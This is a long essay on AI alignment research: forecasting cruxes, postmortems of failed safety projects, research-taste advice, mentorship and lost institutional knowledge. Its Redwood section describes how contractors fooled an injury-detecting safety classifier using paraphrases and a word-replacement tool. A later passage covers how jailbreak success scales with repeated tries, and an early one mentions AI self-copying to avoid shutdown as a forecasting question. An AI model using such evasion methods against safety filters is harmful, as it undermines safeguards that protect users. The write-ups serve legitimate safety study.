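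The organisers asked participants to look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. This average can hide bigger movements. Suppose someone's forecast is 20 per cent and would rise to 30 if the tests found these abilities or fall to 15 if they didn't, and they think the second result is twice as likely. The gap between this person and a sceptic near zero would grow by ten points or shrink by five, but the expected change is zero. People whose forecasts are consistent can't expect new evidence to change them on average, so a low score for a crux doesn't prove that the question is unimportant.

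On some questions, the groups were closer than the headline figures suggest. Both thought AI would almost certainly outperform people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause some severe harm within the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or well-being, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

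We can't tell how ordinary researchers would respond from twenty-two people, half chosen because they were worried and half because they weren't. Scholars in other fields report more change in their beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of people who had done research with an intellectual opponent, about 34 per cent said that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they hadn't and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, but nobody can run one on what will happen in 2100.

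### Is the crux the real reason?

When Ngo called a belief a crux, he was predicting that giving it up would change his mind about the question being debated. People can be wrong about such predictions. If, as Polanyi argued, they rely on clues they can't list, they may just name the most presentable reason when asked.

Yudkowsky raised a related problem in a note at the top of the first log. He asked readers not to describe anything he said as his main idea or key point, because what he says depends on where the other person gets stuck. Years earlier, he had argued that superintelligence was possible because people doubted even that. A transcript therefore records which of his premises Ngo doubted, and someone with different doubts could read all of it without finding the argument they needed.

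Some disagreements may also be impossible to settle with a forecast. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the opinions about AI risk on a popular podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. A bet can resolve a factual premise. It helps much less with a causal one, such as whether skill at science brings skill at seizing power, unless both sides can agree on an event that is likely if the premise is true and unlikely if it is false. Ngo and Yudkowsky never found such an event, and Christiano and Yudkowsky found only the Olympiad.

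In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, one highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Giving weight to peers' views can be reasonable, because well-informed colleagues may know things you don't. But if everyone in a group is waiting for the others to change their minds, arguing with one member at a time will rarely persuade any of them, and the technical cruxes they offer in a debate may be only part of why they hold their beliefs.

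## What do published postmortems record?

A postmortem is an account of what people tried, what went wrong and why, written after a project ends. People explaining a failure may give the most presentable reason, so a useful postmortem gives readers a way to check. It includes the original aim, because people tend to lower their aims afterwards without noticing. It also describes what the team did, what happened and what they suspect the cause was. It gives the evidence for that cause separately, because even people who worked on the project may be guessing. Finally, it lists what the team would do differently, which forces them to commit to a cause. In 2020, MIRI said its main project had "largely failed" and gave three possible causes, but no evidence for choosing between them.

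Few alignment projects have an account that covers all of this. The fullest concerns the first research project at Redwood Research.

### A filter for violent stories

Redwood began the project in 2021, at Paul Christiano's suggestion. Most work on aligning language models tried to make them behave well on average. Redwood wanted a system that would never fail in one particular way, because a single failure by a powerful AI might cause a catastrophe. The project's harmless stand-in for catastrophe was a story in which somebody gets hurt.

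*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a language model trained on fan fiction read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury, and the system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold. The team hoped to build a system that never let an injury through, as far as the team could tell.

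Its method was adversarial training, which means finding inputs that a model gets wrong and training the model on them. The team trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets and then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages that they considered injurious but that the classifier scored below 5 per cent. This produced 1,492 training snippets. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the team trained on 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier had accepted as harmless. Labellers judged only 21 per cent of these injurious. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, starting with the one that would lower the score most. The contractors produced 4,904 rewrites for training.

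The final filter discarded any sentence with a score above about 0.2 per cent, and so rejected more than half of what the story model wrote. This barely reduced the quality of the stories. Raters preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one in 49.4 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no loss.

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time an attacker needed. Contractors with the tool took 13 minutes on average to fool the baseline classifier and 26 to fool the final one. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44. But adversarial training made no visible difference on ordinary stories. Among 100,033 fresh snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and each classifier missed two of those. Nearly all of the low miss rate came from the strict threshold. Two misses are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01 to 0.3 per cent, so the test couldn't have detected even a halving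 of that rate.

### "His eyes exploded"

Redwood's first announcement presented the work as progress towards techniques that might make deceptive AI substantially less likely. One reader asked, "did this whole thing actually work?" He had hoped the method would make the classifier many times harder to fool, but it had only doubled the effort needed to fool it.

In September 2022 the team published a follow-up that largely agreed with him. The team wrote that it had fallen well short of its aim and that the announcement had been too positive. It regretted giving a misleading impression and added a notice to the top of the original post.

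The follow-up also reported new tests, including one in which a team member spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a sentence that begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The rest of the sentence is near-nonsense about patrol vehicles and night-time spying, because the team member had replaced many of the words with whichever ones lowered the score most. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10 per cent, low enough to pass even the strict filter.

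Another test showed that the classifier had barely learned from the attacks. With an ordinary cut-off of 50 per cent, it classified more than 99 per cent of the held-out rewrites as harmless, although people had labelled most of them injurious. The team thought the classifier, a small model with 304 million parameters, wasn't capable enough to learn much from about 6,000 examples.

Redwood's model hadn't learned the attacks used in its adversarial training, so the team said it hadn't demonstrated a negative result. To show that adversarial training can't make a model reliable, researchers need a model that has learned the attacks and still fails on new ones. In Redwood's case, the problem might have been poor training rather than the idea itself. DeepMind's researchers faced much the same doubt about their sparse autoencoders.

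The team suspected several causes. The contractors' examples were mostly borderline, such as a remark implying that somebody had slit a throat the day before, so the classifier rarely trained on anything as blatant as exploding eyes. The team had also retrained the classifier only once while it collected the tool-assisted rewrites, and many contractors found a trick that worked and kept using it. The classifier may have learned only to recognise those tricks, in which case the doubled attack times overstate how robust it had become. The task was also a poor model of the danger, because the classifier could fail just by not understanding that a passage involved an injury, whereas the catastrophes that worried Redwood would take skill to bring about.

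The first of these is well supported. The team had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the injury, which rewards borderline cases, and labellers marked only 46 per cent of the first-round snippets as injurious. The second is plausible but untested, because nobody repeated the project with more frequent retraining. A reader asked why the team was stopping even though it had a list of remedies. Ziegler answered that applying them all would basically mean starting again, and that the team would learn faster from simpler tasks.

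### Could anyone have seen it coming?

In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, the anonymous account Omega argued that Redwood's failure was "wholly unsurprising". The people behind the account, who spent at least 50 hours on the critique, pointed out that hundreds or even thousands of researchers had been trying for almost a decade to defend models against adversarial inputs, with little success. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best defence still classified fewer than half the images correctly after an attacker made barely perceptible changes. Redwood's problem was harder because it let attackers write anything they liked. Omega thought Redwood could have saved considerable time and money by reading more of the literature and talking to specialists.

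Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood on its next attempts, replied that you could tell an equally convincing story about any ambitious project that fails. People had advised him against many of his most successful projects, expecting them to fail. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem and blamed its execution, though he would have made the problem simpler. The team had taken on both unrestricted attackers and a definition of failure that only people could judge, although it mainly cared about the attackers. Redwood said it had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before it started.

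Steinhardt seems right in general, because a project that will probably fail can still be a good bet. Suppose that specialists correctly give a project a 5 per cent chance of success, and that success would be worth 50 times the cost. The expected return is 2.5 times the cost, but the project would fail 19 times out of 20, and each time a critic could truthfully say that failure was likely. Omega needed to show that the bet was bad, or that Redwood had no new idea to justify it. Omega later clarified that it did not object to the choice of problem and was making the second argument. Steinhardt also conceded that Redwood, in its later work on the problem, lost a few weeks to a difficulty that the literature already covered.

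The same dispute arises over the field as a whole. *What just happened*, a 2026 retrospective on AI alignment, argues that the alignment community set out to advance alignment ahead of AI capabilities and mostly did the reverse. One commenter suggested that capabilities may have been much easier to advance. If so, it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake, because there may have been no better route, and there is no way to test whether there was one.

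A forecast written before the start would help with smaller projects, because it shows what people believed before they knew the outcome. Redwood's accounts don't include a forecast like this, but one startup's account does.

### A company, a summer programme and a platform

Søren Elverlin founded AISafety.com in 2021 to automate office work for companies with GPT-3, in return for data that might be useful for alignment research. His *Retrospective* (2023) says that he gave the startup a 20 per cent chance of success in November 2021 and that his colleagues agreed. The application that won it a $50,000 grant gave a 60 per cent chance of failure. The figures may be consistent, since he became more confident after finding a client in spring 2022 and a project can partly succeed, but it is unclear which one he believed when he applied.

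Elverlin wanted to know whether GPT-3's mistakes at work revealed a general inability to reason strategically. For example, a customer might ask for a delivery date that the company would narrowly miss. A human clerk who saw a large profit would bend the rules, but his startup couldn't get GPT-3 to do so. After spending 18 months and about $55,000 of his own money, Elverlin gave up because his main client had started a competing project, Microsoft was about to put language models into Office, and tests with GPT-4 suggested that GPT-3 had just been a weak model. The GPT-4 result is a research finding that readers could easily miss in an account of a failed business.

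The *Moonshot Alignment Program* invited researchers to spend five weeks, from 2 August to 6 September, on getting values into AI models and showing that the methods scale. It promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants. According to *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, the organiser's account, 298 people applied, so all of them were due feedback. Nobody on the team except the organiser had both the time and the judgement to write it. At 20 minutes each, the replies would take about 99 hours. The team lost several more days to a teammate's custom software for ranking applicants, and the research guides needed far more reading and mathematics than expected. The programme started two weeks late, and about 15 people took part.

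The organiser blames the low turnout on the late, disorganised start. That probably explains some of it, but people often sign up for free programmes and don't come, and the organiser would have rejected some applicants anyway. The account doesn't give the number accepted, which is the figure to compare with 15. It also leaves out what the participants' research found, although research was the purpose of the programme.

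Coordinal Research set out to build a platform where a safety researcher could type a request, such as to replicate a result with one change, and AI agents would run the experiments. In their funding pitch, Mehta and Thibodeau wrote that they had met through an incubator for AI safety organisations and cited their strong backgrounds in research and engineering. They raised $125,000 from an investor in 2025. Ronak Mehta's postmortem, published in 2026, describes how he split with Jacques Thibodeau that October and with a second cofounder the following January. (An earlier partnership, from the incubator, had already ended before he and Thibodeau began working together.)

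Mehta then spent about $30,000 on computing in a month to improve his agents' results on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven AI research tasks. Excluding outliers, their average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624, where 1 matches METR's reference solution. But a friend who tried the app couldn't work out how to use it, and in April a large funder, Coefficient Giving, declined his $1 million budget.

Mehta concludes that AI companies build research tools faster than an outside group can. An early version of his own tool lost its purpose when Anthropic released Claude Code. He also says that he was doing three jobs, raised too little money to stop fundraising, and hid his work until he thought it was good enough. He suspects that a grant too small for the job can do harm, because it keeps people trying without letting them succeed.

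| Project | Suspected causes | Evidence offered | What they would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood's classifier | Borderline attacks, too little retraining, a weak model | Instructions to contractors; the classifier's failure to learn the attacks | Train on the worst failures and retrain often |
| AISafety.com | Lost client, competition from Microsoft, a research question that dissolved | The client's month of stalling; tests with GPT-4 | Test demand sooner, by doing the work by hand |
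| Moonshot | Feedback for everyone, unfinished guides | The organiser's memory of where the time went | Feedback for 50 people, three months' preparation |
| Coordinal | Too little money, too many jobs, work shown too late | One confused user; a funder's refusal | Publish benchmark results 6 to 10 months earlier |

A reader suggested the change listed for AISafety.com by asking why the team hadn't quietly done the client's work itself before building anything. Elverlin agreed that this might have let the startup fail faster, which he thought highly desirable.

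### What the writers leave out

Each of these accounts explains one failure, usually from one person's memory, so the causes are hard to test. Mehta, for instance, concluded that he probably should have put made-up estimates of reduced risk in his grant applications, which he had refused to do. But the reason Coefficient Giving gave him was a lack of research experience, which invented numbers wouldn't have fixed. A reader told him that refusing to invent them was perfectly reasonable. Thomas Kwa's account of his year at MIRI is more informative about causes because his teammates, and eventually his mentor, added their own versions.

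Writers also leave things out to protect people. Mehta showed his draft to both former cofounders, said little about why they had parted, and told readers to assume the standard reasons. So his account omits the causes of two of the biggest events in the story. Elverlin's client wanted to stay anonymous, so readers can't ask why it chose its own software. *What just happened?*, another 2026 essay on the field, attributes some of this reticence to people's wish to stay in existing networks of power and money. Mehta is a partial exception because he openly criticises the funding system, though he doesn't name his investor.

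Redwood's follow-up, too, was incomplete, admitting that the first announcement had been too positive without explaining how that had happened. Buck Shlegeris gave an explanation more than three years later, when he and Greenblatt, both leaders at Redwood, discussed the project in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. He said that Redwood had been competing with Anthropic for staff and had felt a lot of pressure to look strong and competent. A small organisation could hardly have published that in 2022, while it was still hiring.

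Shlegeris also drew different lessons from those in the 2022 follow-up, which had concentrated on training data and the choice of task. He thought Redwood should have expected its first machine learning paper to go badly and started with a one-month project, so that its mistakes would waste less time. Both sets of lessons may be right, but a team that read only the first could have fixed the training data and still spent a year on the wrong project.

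Most failed projects are never written up. Omega estimated that writing up research takes 10 to 20 per cent of a project's time, and believed that Redwood had never written up a significant share of its work. In the podcast, Ryan Greenblatt gave the example of his attempt to explain how small language models choose between "is" and "was". He found many overlapping rules with no simple description, which helped to turn Redwood against the kind of interpretability research it was doing. Most of the work was never published, so someone planning a similar study would have had to hear about it from Greenblatt, who can no longer remember all the rules.

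Published postmortems probably overrepresent certain kinds of failure. Elverlin and Mehta were winding down and had no product left to protect. The Moonshot organiser planned to run the programme again and described the mistakes as largely fixable, which would also reassure future applicants. A researcher who needs the same funder next year and has no remedy to offer has less reason to write a postmortem.

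### Did anyone change course?

Redwood changed course in its next adversarial training experiments, using simple tasks that a program could check, as the follow-up had proposed, so the team no longer had to wait for contractors. Steinhardt says that Redwood dropped this line of work after several months of disappointing progress, and that it should have been able to decide to stop after one or two. By early 2023 Redwood had also adopted a rule of trying the simplest method first and comparing everything else with it. Shlegeris thinks this rule was a response to Redwood's earlier mistakes. Redwood's team had made the mistakes themselves, so they might have changed course without publishing anything.

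It is much harder to find a case where strangers redesigned a project because they had read a postmortem. The most likely candidate would be Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen chatbot conversations for attempts to get dangerous information. They resemble Redwood's filter, and their developers also hired people to attack them. But when Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez, who worked on them, whether Redwood's paper had helped, Perez said it hadn't had much influence. Greenblatt wondered, mostly as a joke, whether Redwood might have helped by training the contractors, if Anthropic had used the same ones.

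Coordinal shows how a lesson can go unused. In 2023 Elverlin described a small alignment startup that built its product before testing demand and then found a much larger company moving into its market. Mehta described both problems again in 2026, and his account doesn't mention AISafety.com. He may not have read Elverlin's retrospective, or he may have thought his own case was different. Founders hear from many sources that they should show people their work early, and Mehta called ignoring this advice a "standard mistake".

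## How much research skill can written advice pass on?

Experienced alignment researchers have published a lot of advice on how to do research. LessWrong's *Research Taste* page lists 30 posts. MAIA, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommends essays of research advice by Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano in its alignment course.

Much of the advice concerns research taste, the ability to judge which problems, methods and explanations will be fruitful before the results are in. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah uses the term roughly to mean choosing good problems. In *My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) applies it to any research decision where there is no obvious way to find the right answer. Such decisions include which experiment to run next, whether to believe a surprising result, and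 when to stop.

Nanda's wider definition is more useful because some of the decisions it covers take much longer to learn than others. Researchers usually find out within days that an experiment was badly designed, but they may take months or years to find out that they chose a bad problem. Someone who runs four experiments a week and starts two projects a year gets about 1,000 lessons in designing experiments over five years, and ten in choosing problems. Nanda thinks talent matters, but he denies that taste is innate and compares it to a neural network that starts out bad and improves with data.

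### Advice for people who run experiments

Nanda had supervised more than 20 papers when he wrote *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), which divides a project into four stages. Researchers choose a problem, explore it to gain information, test specific hypotheses until they are convinced, and compress what they found into a few claims with enough evidence to persuade a sceptic.

The most useful part of Nanda's advice explains why new researchers often get stuck early and feel bad about having no hypothesis and no obvious next step. Nanda thinks they are still exploring but believe they should already be testing hypotheses. Someone who wonders what chat training changes in a model doesn't need a hypothesis yet. They need to run many quick experiments, plot the data in several ways, and keep asking whether they are learning enough for the time they spend. Later they may suspect that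 the model stores a summary of the user's request at the marker that ends the user's turn, which is specific enough to test. A beginner can use this advice straight away, without Nanda's skill at judging results.

Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) gives specific, often numerical advice. When he judges collaborators, he gives about 70 per cent of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly and 20 per cent to steering the project. He tells them to test an idea first in the way that takes the least effort, by sending 10 to 100 messages to a chatbot. If that isn't enough, they should add worked examples to the prompt, then sample many answers and keep the best, then fine-tune the model. Reinforcement learning is generally a last resort. Experiments that people run often should take no more than about 16 hours, so that results from an evening run are ready the next day. He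 considers reading papers generally unimportant compared with running experiments, except at the start of a project or when a paper is directly relevant.

Some of his tips are the kind that usually stay in one laboratory. One of them, about choosing what to plot, takes a reader two minutes to learn. He and his colleagues studied a way of getting past a model's refusals by trying many variations of a request, and they found a regular pattern only after they changed what they plotted. Suppose the success rate after N tries is exp(−aN⁻ᵇ), with a = 4.6 and b = 0.5. It rises from 1 per cent after one try to 63 per cent after 100 and 95 per cent after 10,000, which looks like an ordinary curve flattening out. But −log(success rate) equals aN⁻ᵇ, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so researchers can extend the line to predict the success rate after more tries.

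### Which step should come first?

Perez takes his main principle from Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor who advised Redwood. Steinhardt wrote that researchers should "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate", and in a 2018 essay he turned this into a calculation. He used to do the easy parts of a project first, and lost that work whenever a hard part proved impossible. He now recommends starting with the step that has the highest chance of failing per hour of work. This isn't always the hardest step, because some steps are hard only because they take a long time.

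Suppose a project needs a dataset, which takes 12 hours to build and has a 90 per cent chance of working out. It also needs a model that shows the behaviour being studied. Checking the model takes 2 hours, and there is a 65 per cent chance that it shows the behaviour. If either step fails, the project ends. Building the dataset first takes 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 13.8 hours on average, because there is a 10 per cent chance of never reaching the check. Checking the model first takes 2 + 0.65 × 12 = 9.8 hours on average, which saves 4 hours.

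In general, if steps A and B take times T_A and T_B and succeed with probabilities p_A and p_B, A should come first when

T_A + p_A·T_B < T_B + p_B·T_A, which is the same as (1 − p_A)/T_A > (1 − p_B)/T_B.

The chance of failure per hour is 0.175 for the check and 0.008 for the dataset. With more than two steps, sorting the whole list by (1 − p)/T gives the best order, because the inequality applies to any two neighbouring steps. Steinhardt mistakenly thought this method would require comparing every possible order.

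This formula assumes that a step can fail only at the end, whereas Steinhardt's alternative assumes that it can fail at any moment, at a constant rate λ = −ln(p)/T. The alternative gives 0.215 for the check and 0.009 for the dataset, so the order stays the same. The two formulas give different orders for another of his examples, which has a half-hour step with a 90 per cent chance of success and a four-hour step with a 40 per cent chance. But the right order saves only six minutes under the first assumption and between one and two minutes under the second, so the choice of formula hardly matters there.

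Researchers can often gain more by finding a test that takes less work. Before building the dataset, they could download a few thousand examples and read some of them. Steinhardt recommends testing every part of a project this way, as far as possible, before doing any part properly.

The order the formula gives still depends on the probabilities the researcher enters. A beginner who is 99 per cent sure that the model will show the behaviour gets the opposite order and loses the four hours. Steinhardt admits that he makes his numbers up and can only distinguish rough bands of probability. His rule makes good use of a researcher's sense of what is likely to fail, but researchers have to get that sense elsewhere.

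### Building a proposal and breaking it

Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) describes how he works on theory. He alternates between thinking of a plausible way to align an AI and thinking of a plausible story about how it would fail. He wants a method that works in the worst case, so one plausible story is enough to reject a proposal. If he can't find a story, he adds detail to the proposal to make one easier to find. If every proposal looks doomed and he has no new ideas, he checks the stories for contradictions, or tries to combine them into a reason the problem can't be solved.

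One proposal was to search for a model of the world that people can understand and that predicts the data, such as what a camera will show. Christiano imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms. People could use its model to predict the camera's picture without learning whether somebody had tampered with the camera. He noticed that this story was impossible, since the computer running the simulation would have to be part of what it simulated. But an AI that reasoned with unfamiliar concepts instead of atoms would have the same problem with tampering, so he kept the objection and went back to improving the proposal.

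Mark Xu thought that Christiano's description left out too many steps, and tried to supply them in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* (2022). In his process, the theorist first decides what they want to happen in realistic cases and translates that into cases simple enough to work out by hand. They then write a general algorithm that gives the right answers in the simple cases, and look for cases where it gives wrong ones. Xu would start to worry if he spent more than about three days on any one of these steps.

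A simple case might be a diamond watched by two cameras. Let d mean that the diamond is there, and let h₁ and h₂ mean that someone has hacked the first or second camera. Each camera shows a diamond if there is one or if someone has hacked it:

x = d OR h₁, y = d OR h₂.

An AI asked whether the diamond is there should report d, which is true when the diamond is there. If it instead reports "x AND y", meaning that both cameras show a diamond, it will be wrong when someone has stolen the diamond and hacked both cameras. If a single hack, h, controls both cameras, then x and y both equal d OR h. Swapping d and h leaves these formulas unchanged, so no method that uses only the formulas can tell the diamond from the hack. Xu would then ask what the formulas leave out of the real situation.

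Xu gives no such examples for writing the general algorithm or for finding cases that break it, saying both times that they would need too much context to write down. Readers therefore get the questions he asks himself, such as whether he can be more specific, but don't see him answer them where an example would help most. He also says that most of the document came out of long conversations with Christiano.

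### Try a model today, or think first?

Perez wants people to send a message to a model before doing almost anything else, while Christiano wants to start with pen and paper. Steinhardt's rule explains most of this difference. Perez studies how language models behave, and trying an idea on a model is the quickest way to find out that it's wrong. Christiano wants a method that works whatever future networks learn. No experiment on a current model can show that a method will do this, but a failure story can rule a method out before anyone writes code. Perez also says in *How I select alignment research projects* (2024) that he doesn't have particularly strong intuitions about alignment, which is another reason to test early.

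They probably still differ over how much can be learned without a model. Christiano himself thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experiments would matter, so he wanted people to work on theory and experiments at the same time.

Xu tells theorists to know what they hope to learn before they start a calculation, and to have concrete progress to point to every few days or weeks. One reader raised a more basic objection, that this advice would have kept Darwin from sailing on the *Beagle* and Faraday from doing many of his experiments. Even after Darwin saw how breeders change animals by selection, he spent about a year without obvious progress before he saw how nature could do the same. The objection is a fair warning against applying Xu's rules to all theory, though Xu had said he was describing one kind. These examples are weaker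 evidence that exploring without a clear goal works, because we remember Darwin and not the naturalists who spent years at sea and discovered nothing important. Nanda thinks exploration should eventually feel like play, but tells beginners not to worry about that yet because it requires well-calibrated intuitions.

The advice on choosing a problem varies most. John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* tells people to start with the Hamming question, which asks what the most important problems in your field are and why you aren't working on them. It then tells them to use whatever they know that others in the field don't. Nanda tells beginners to take a problem from a mentor or extend an existing paper. Perez leaves project selection out of his tips and often sets the direction himself for junior collaborators. Wentworth was writing for people who work alone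 and have no one to give them a problem. Choosing a problem is the decision with the slowest feedback, and the advice for everyone else is largely to rely on someone else's taste.

Research taste learned from someone else can also go out of date. In December 2025, months after his series appeared, Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks and towards work it could test on measurable tasks. He had changed his mind about which projects were worth doing, though the stages of a project were still the same.

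### What the reader still has to supply

Some advice describes what skill looks like without explaining how to get it. Perez gives 25 of his 70 points to the ability to get things to work, which he describes partly by saying that things "just work" when a good collaborator runs them. Nanda says that a good experiment feels clean to him, while a bad one leaves him uneasy and able to think of many other explanations for the result. But a beginner who feels no unease can't tell whether the experiment is good or their intuition is untrained. In a companion post on truth-seeking, Nanda makes the same point about doubting one's own results: "Insufficient skepticism doesn't feel like insufficient skepticism from the inside."

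Knowing when to drop an approach is no easier. Steinhardt advises researchers to look for an argument that an approach can't work before dropping it, rather than giving up just because a few attempts failed or they lost enthusiasm. He once spent months on different approaches to a problem before he saw that they were all failing for the same reason, although he had the data to see it within a couple of weeks. Someone who follows a written rule to look for a common cause still has to notice it, just as someone who knows Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle still has to learn to ride.

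Written advice can, however, tell people how to practise. Nanda recommends writing down a prediction before an experiment and working out afterwards why it was wrong. Before asking a mentor which experiment to run, researchers can guess the answer and the reasons for it. If the mentor disagrees, they can repeat the mentor's argument in their own words and ask what they missed. Wentworth's exercise of predicting his objections to a proposal trains much the same skill. Researchers can also guess a paper's results before reading them, though published papers are a biased sample. Nanda has recorded some of his research sessions, which viewers could pause to guess his next move. But papers and recordings can't correct a mistake in a researcher's own project, and Nanda calls mentors perhaps the biggest accelerator.

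### Do experienced researchers share the same taste?

A mentor's corrections are more valuable if other good researchers would make the same ones. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured such agreement while building a test of whether AI models can judge research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for empirical safety research and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of the researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and again after discussing it in pairs.

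Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Before the discussions, researchers in different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards they agreed 49 per cent of the time, so talking didn't help by itself. Agreement reached 68 per cent for judgements in which a researcher was still strongly confident after the discussion, but these made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. For the final test, the team kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and estimated agreement on these at 77 per cent.

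The researchers may have had some taste despite their low agreement. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². An agreement rate of 53 per cent corresponds to a q of about 62 per cent, and a rate of 68 per cent corresponds to a q of 80 per cent. But shared prejudice could also produce agreement, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. The proposals may also have been harder to tell apart than human ones, since one model wrote them all.

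About 37 per cent of the disagreement in the recorded discussions came from misread, confusing or ambiguous text, or from not knowing about earlier work, so clearer proposals and wider reading should help with it. Another 44 per cent came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave, or from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. A student may therefore learn expectations and judgements from one mentor that another mentor would dispute.

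### What does a mentor add?

Anyone with a working TEA laser could correct a visitor's mistakes on the spot, and research mentors do something similar when they point out what is wrong with a student's plot. A student who has ten decisions corrected at each weekly meeting gets about 250 corrections in six months, perhaps before learning whether the project was a good idea.

The best-documented apprenticeships in alignment are at MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. In the summer 2023 programme, according to MATS, 61 per cent of participants said that at least half of its value had come from their mentor. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and got answers from 72 people, or 46 per cent of them. MATS reports that 10 per cent said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months.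 Another 8 per cent said it had made their publication "much higher" in quality. (These groups may overlap.)

These figures suggest that participants value mentors, but they are weak evidence of how much skill mentors pass on. People who did well may have been more likely to answer, and nobody can know exactly when they would have published otherwise. MATS also gives people colleagues and a reason to work on alignment full time. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, and over 65 per cent have published work. This is also weak evidence, because Anthropic chose and paid them, and some would probably have published anyway.

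MATS has also tried to measure taste directly. Some applicants for its summer 2026 programme took a written test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the scores of 393 of them with mentors' decisions about whom to rank. A randomly chosen ranked applicant outscored a randomly chosen unranked one about 63 per cent of the time. A combined score for research, technical and soft skills did about as well, at 62 per cent. The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03, so the taste test seems to measure something different. But mentors' choices reflect their preferences and don't show who went on to do good research. The 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI tools also averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the best group of honest applicants, so a high score isn't proof of the applicant's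 own taste.

Reviewers also grade the research plans that fellows write during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares these grades with mentors' ratings of the same fellows. In three successive cohorts of 72, 98 and 86 people, the correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. The grades' correlations with the number of later publications were 0.03, −0.04 and 0.04. MATS had already filtered these fellows, which makes such correlations smaller, and recent fellows have had little time to publish. Even so, the grades predicted mentors' ratings only weakly.

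### How could anyone test the advice?

There is almost no direct evidence on whether reading research advice makes people better at research. Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year before he adopted his approach, and then finished a project every four months on average, though he adds that other changes contributed. Perez says that six months into doing research he was bad at implementing ideas quickly, and that he improved a lot with practice. Both are successful researchers describing what worked for them, and people who followed the same advice without success are less likely to write about it.

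A fellowship with 120 places could test the advice by randomly assigning half its fellows to spend a week studying and practising it, while the others spend the week on technical reading. Judges who don't know who was in which group would score everyone's research at the end. The study would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, enough to lift an average fellow above 69 per cent of the comparison group. That is a large effect to expect from a week of study. If half the variation in the judges' scores was noise, the study would need about 250 people for the same chance of detecting it. Many fellows in the comparison group would also have read the advice already, since it is free and popular.

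Testing one procedure on a decision with quick feedback would be easier. Researchers could, for instance, teach Steinhardt's rule to half of a group and give everyone the same short projects, some of which contain a step that can't work. They could then record how many hours each person spends before finding that step.

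## What is lost when a safety team dissolves or an institute closes?

When a safety team breaks up, its papers and published code survive, and most of its members find other jobs. Unfinished drafts are more likely to disappear, along with tools that one person maintained and the memory of what the team had tried and dropped. The members also lose mentors who could correct them and colleagues to whom they could show half-formed ideas.

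Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, said that August that only about 16 of its roughly 30 AGI safety staff remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). If the 14 who left were a random sample, anything that only one of the 30 knew had a 47 per cent chance of being lost. For something that three people knew, the chance that all three left was (14/30) × (13/29) × (12/28), or 9 per cent. Thirty people also form 435 pairs and 16 people form 120, so the departures broke up 72 per cent of the pairs, though many of those pairs had probably never worked together. The sample wasn't random, however. Several of the most senior people left, which put whatever only they knew at greater risk.

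### Nineteen years at Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) did some of the earliest academic work on AI risk. Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005 with funding for three years, and it had about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic. It closed on 16 April 2024, after the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The closure was not due to a lack of donors. Open Philanthropy had given FHI £13.3 million in 2018, but much of that went unspent because the faculty had little capacity for hiring and in 2020 froze both hiring and fundraising.

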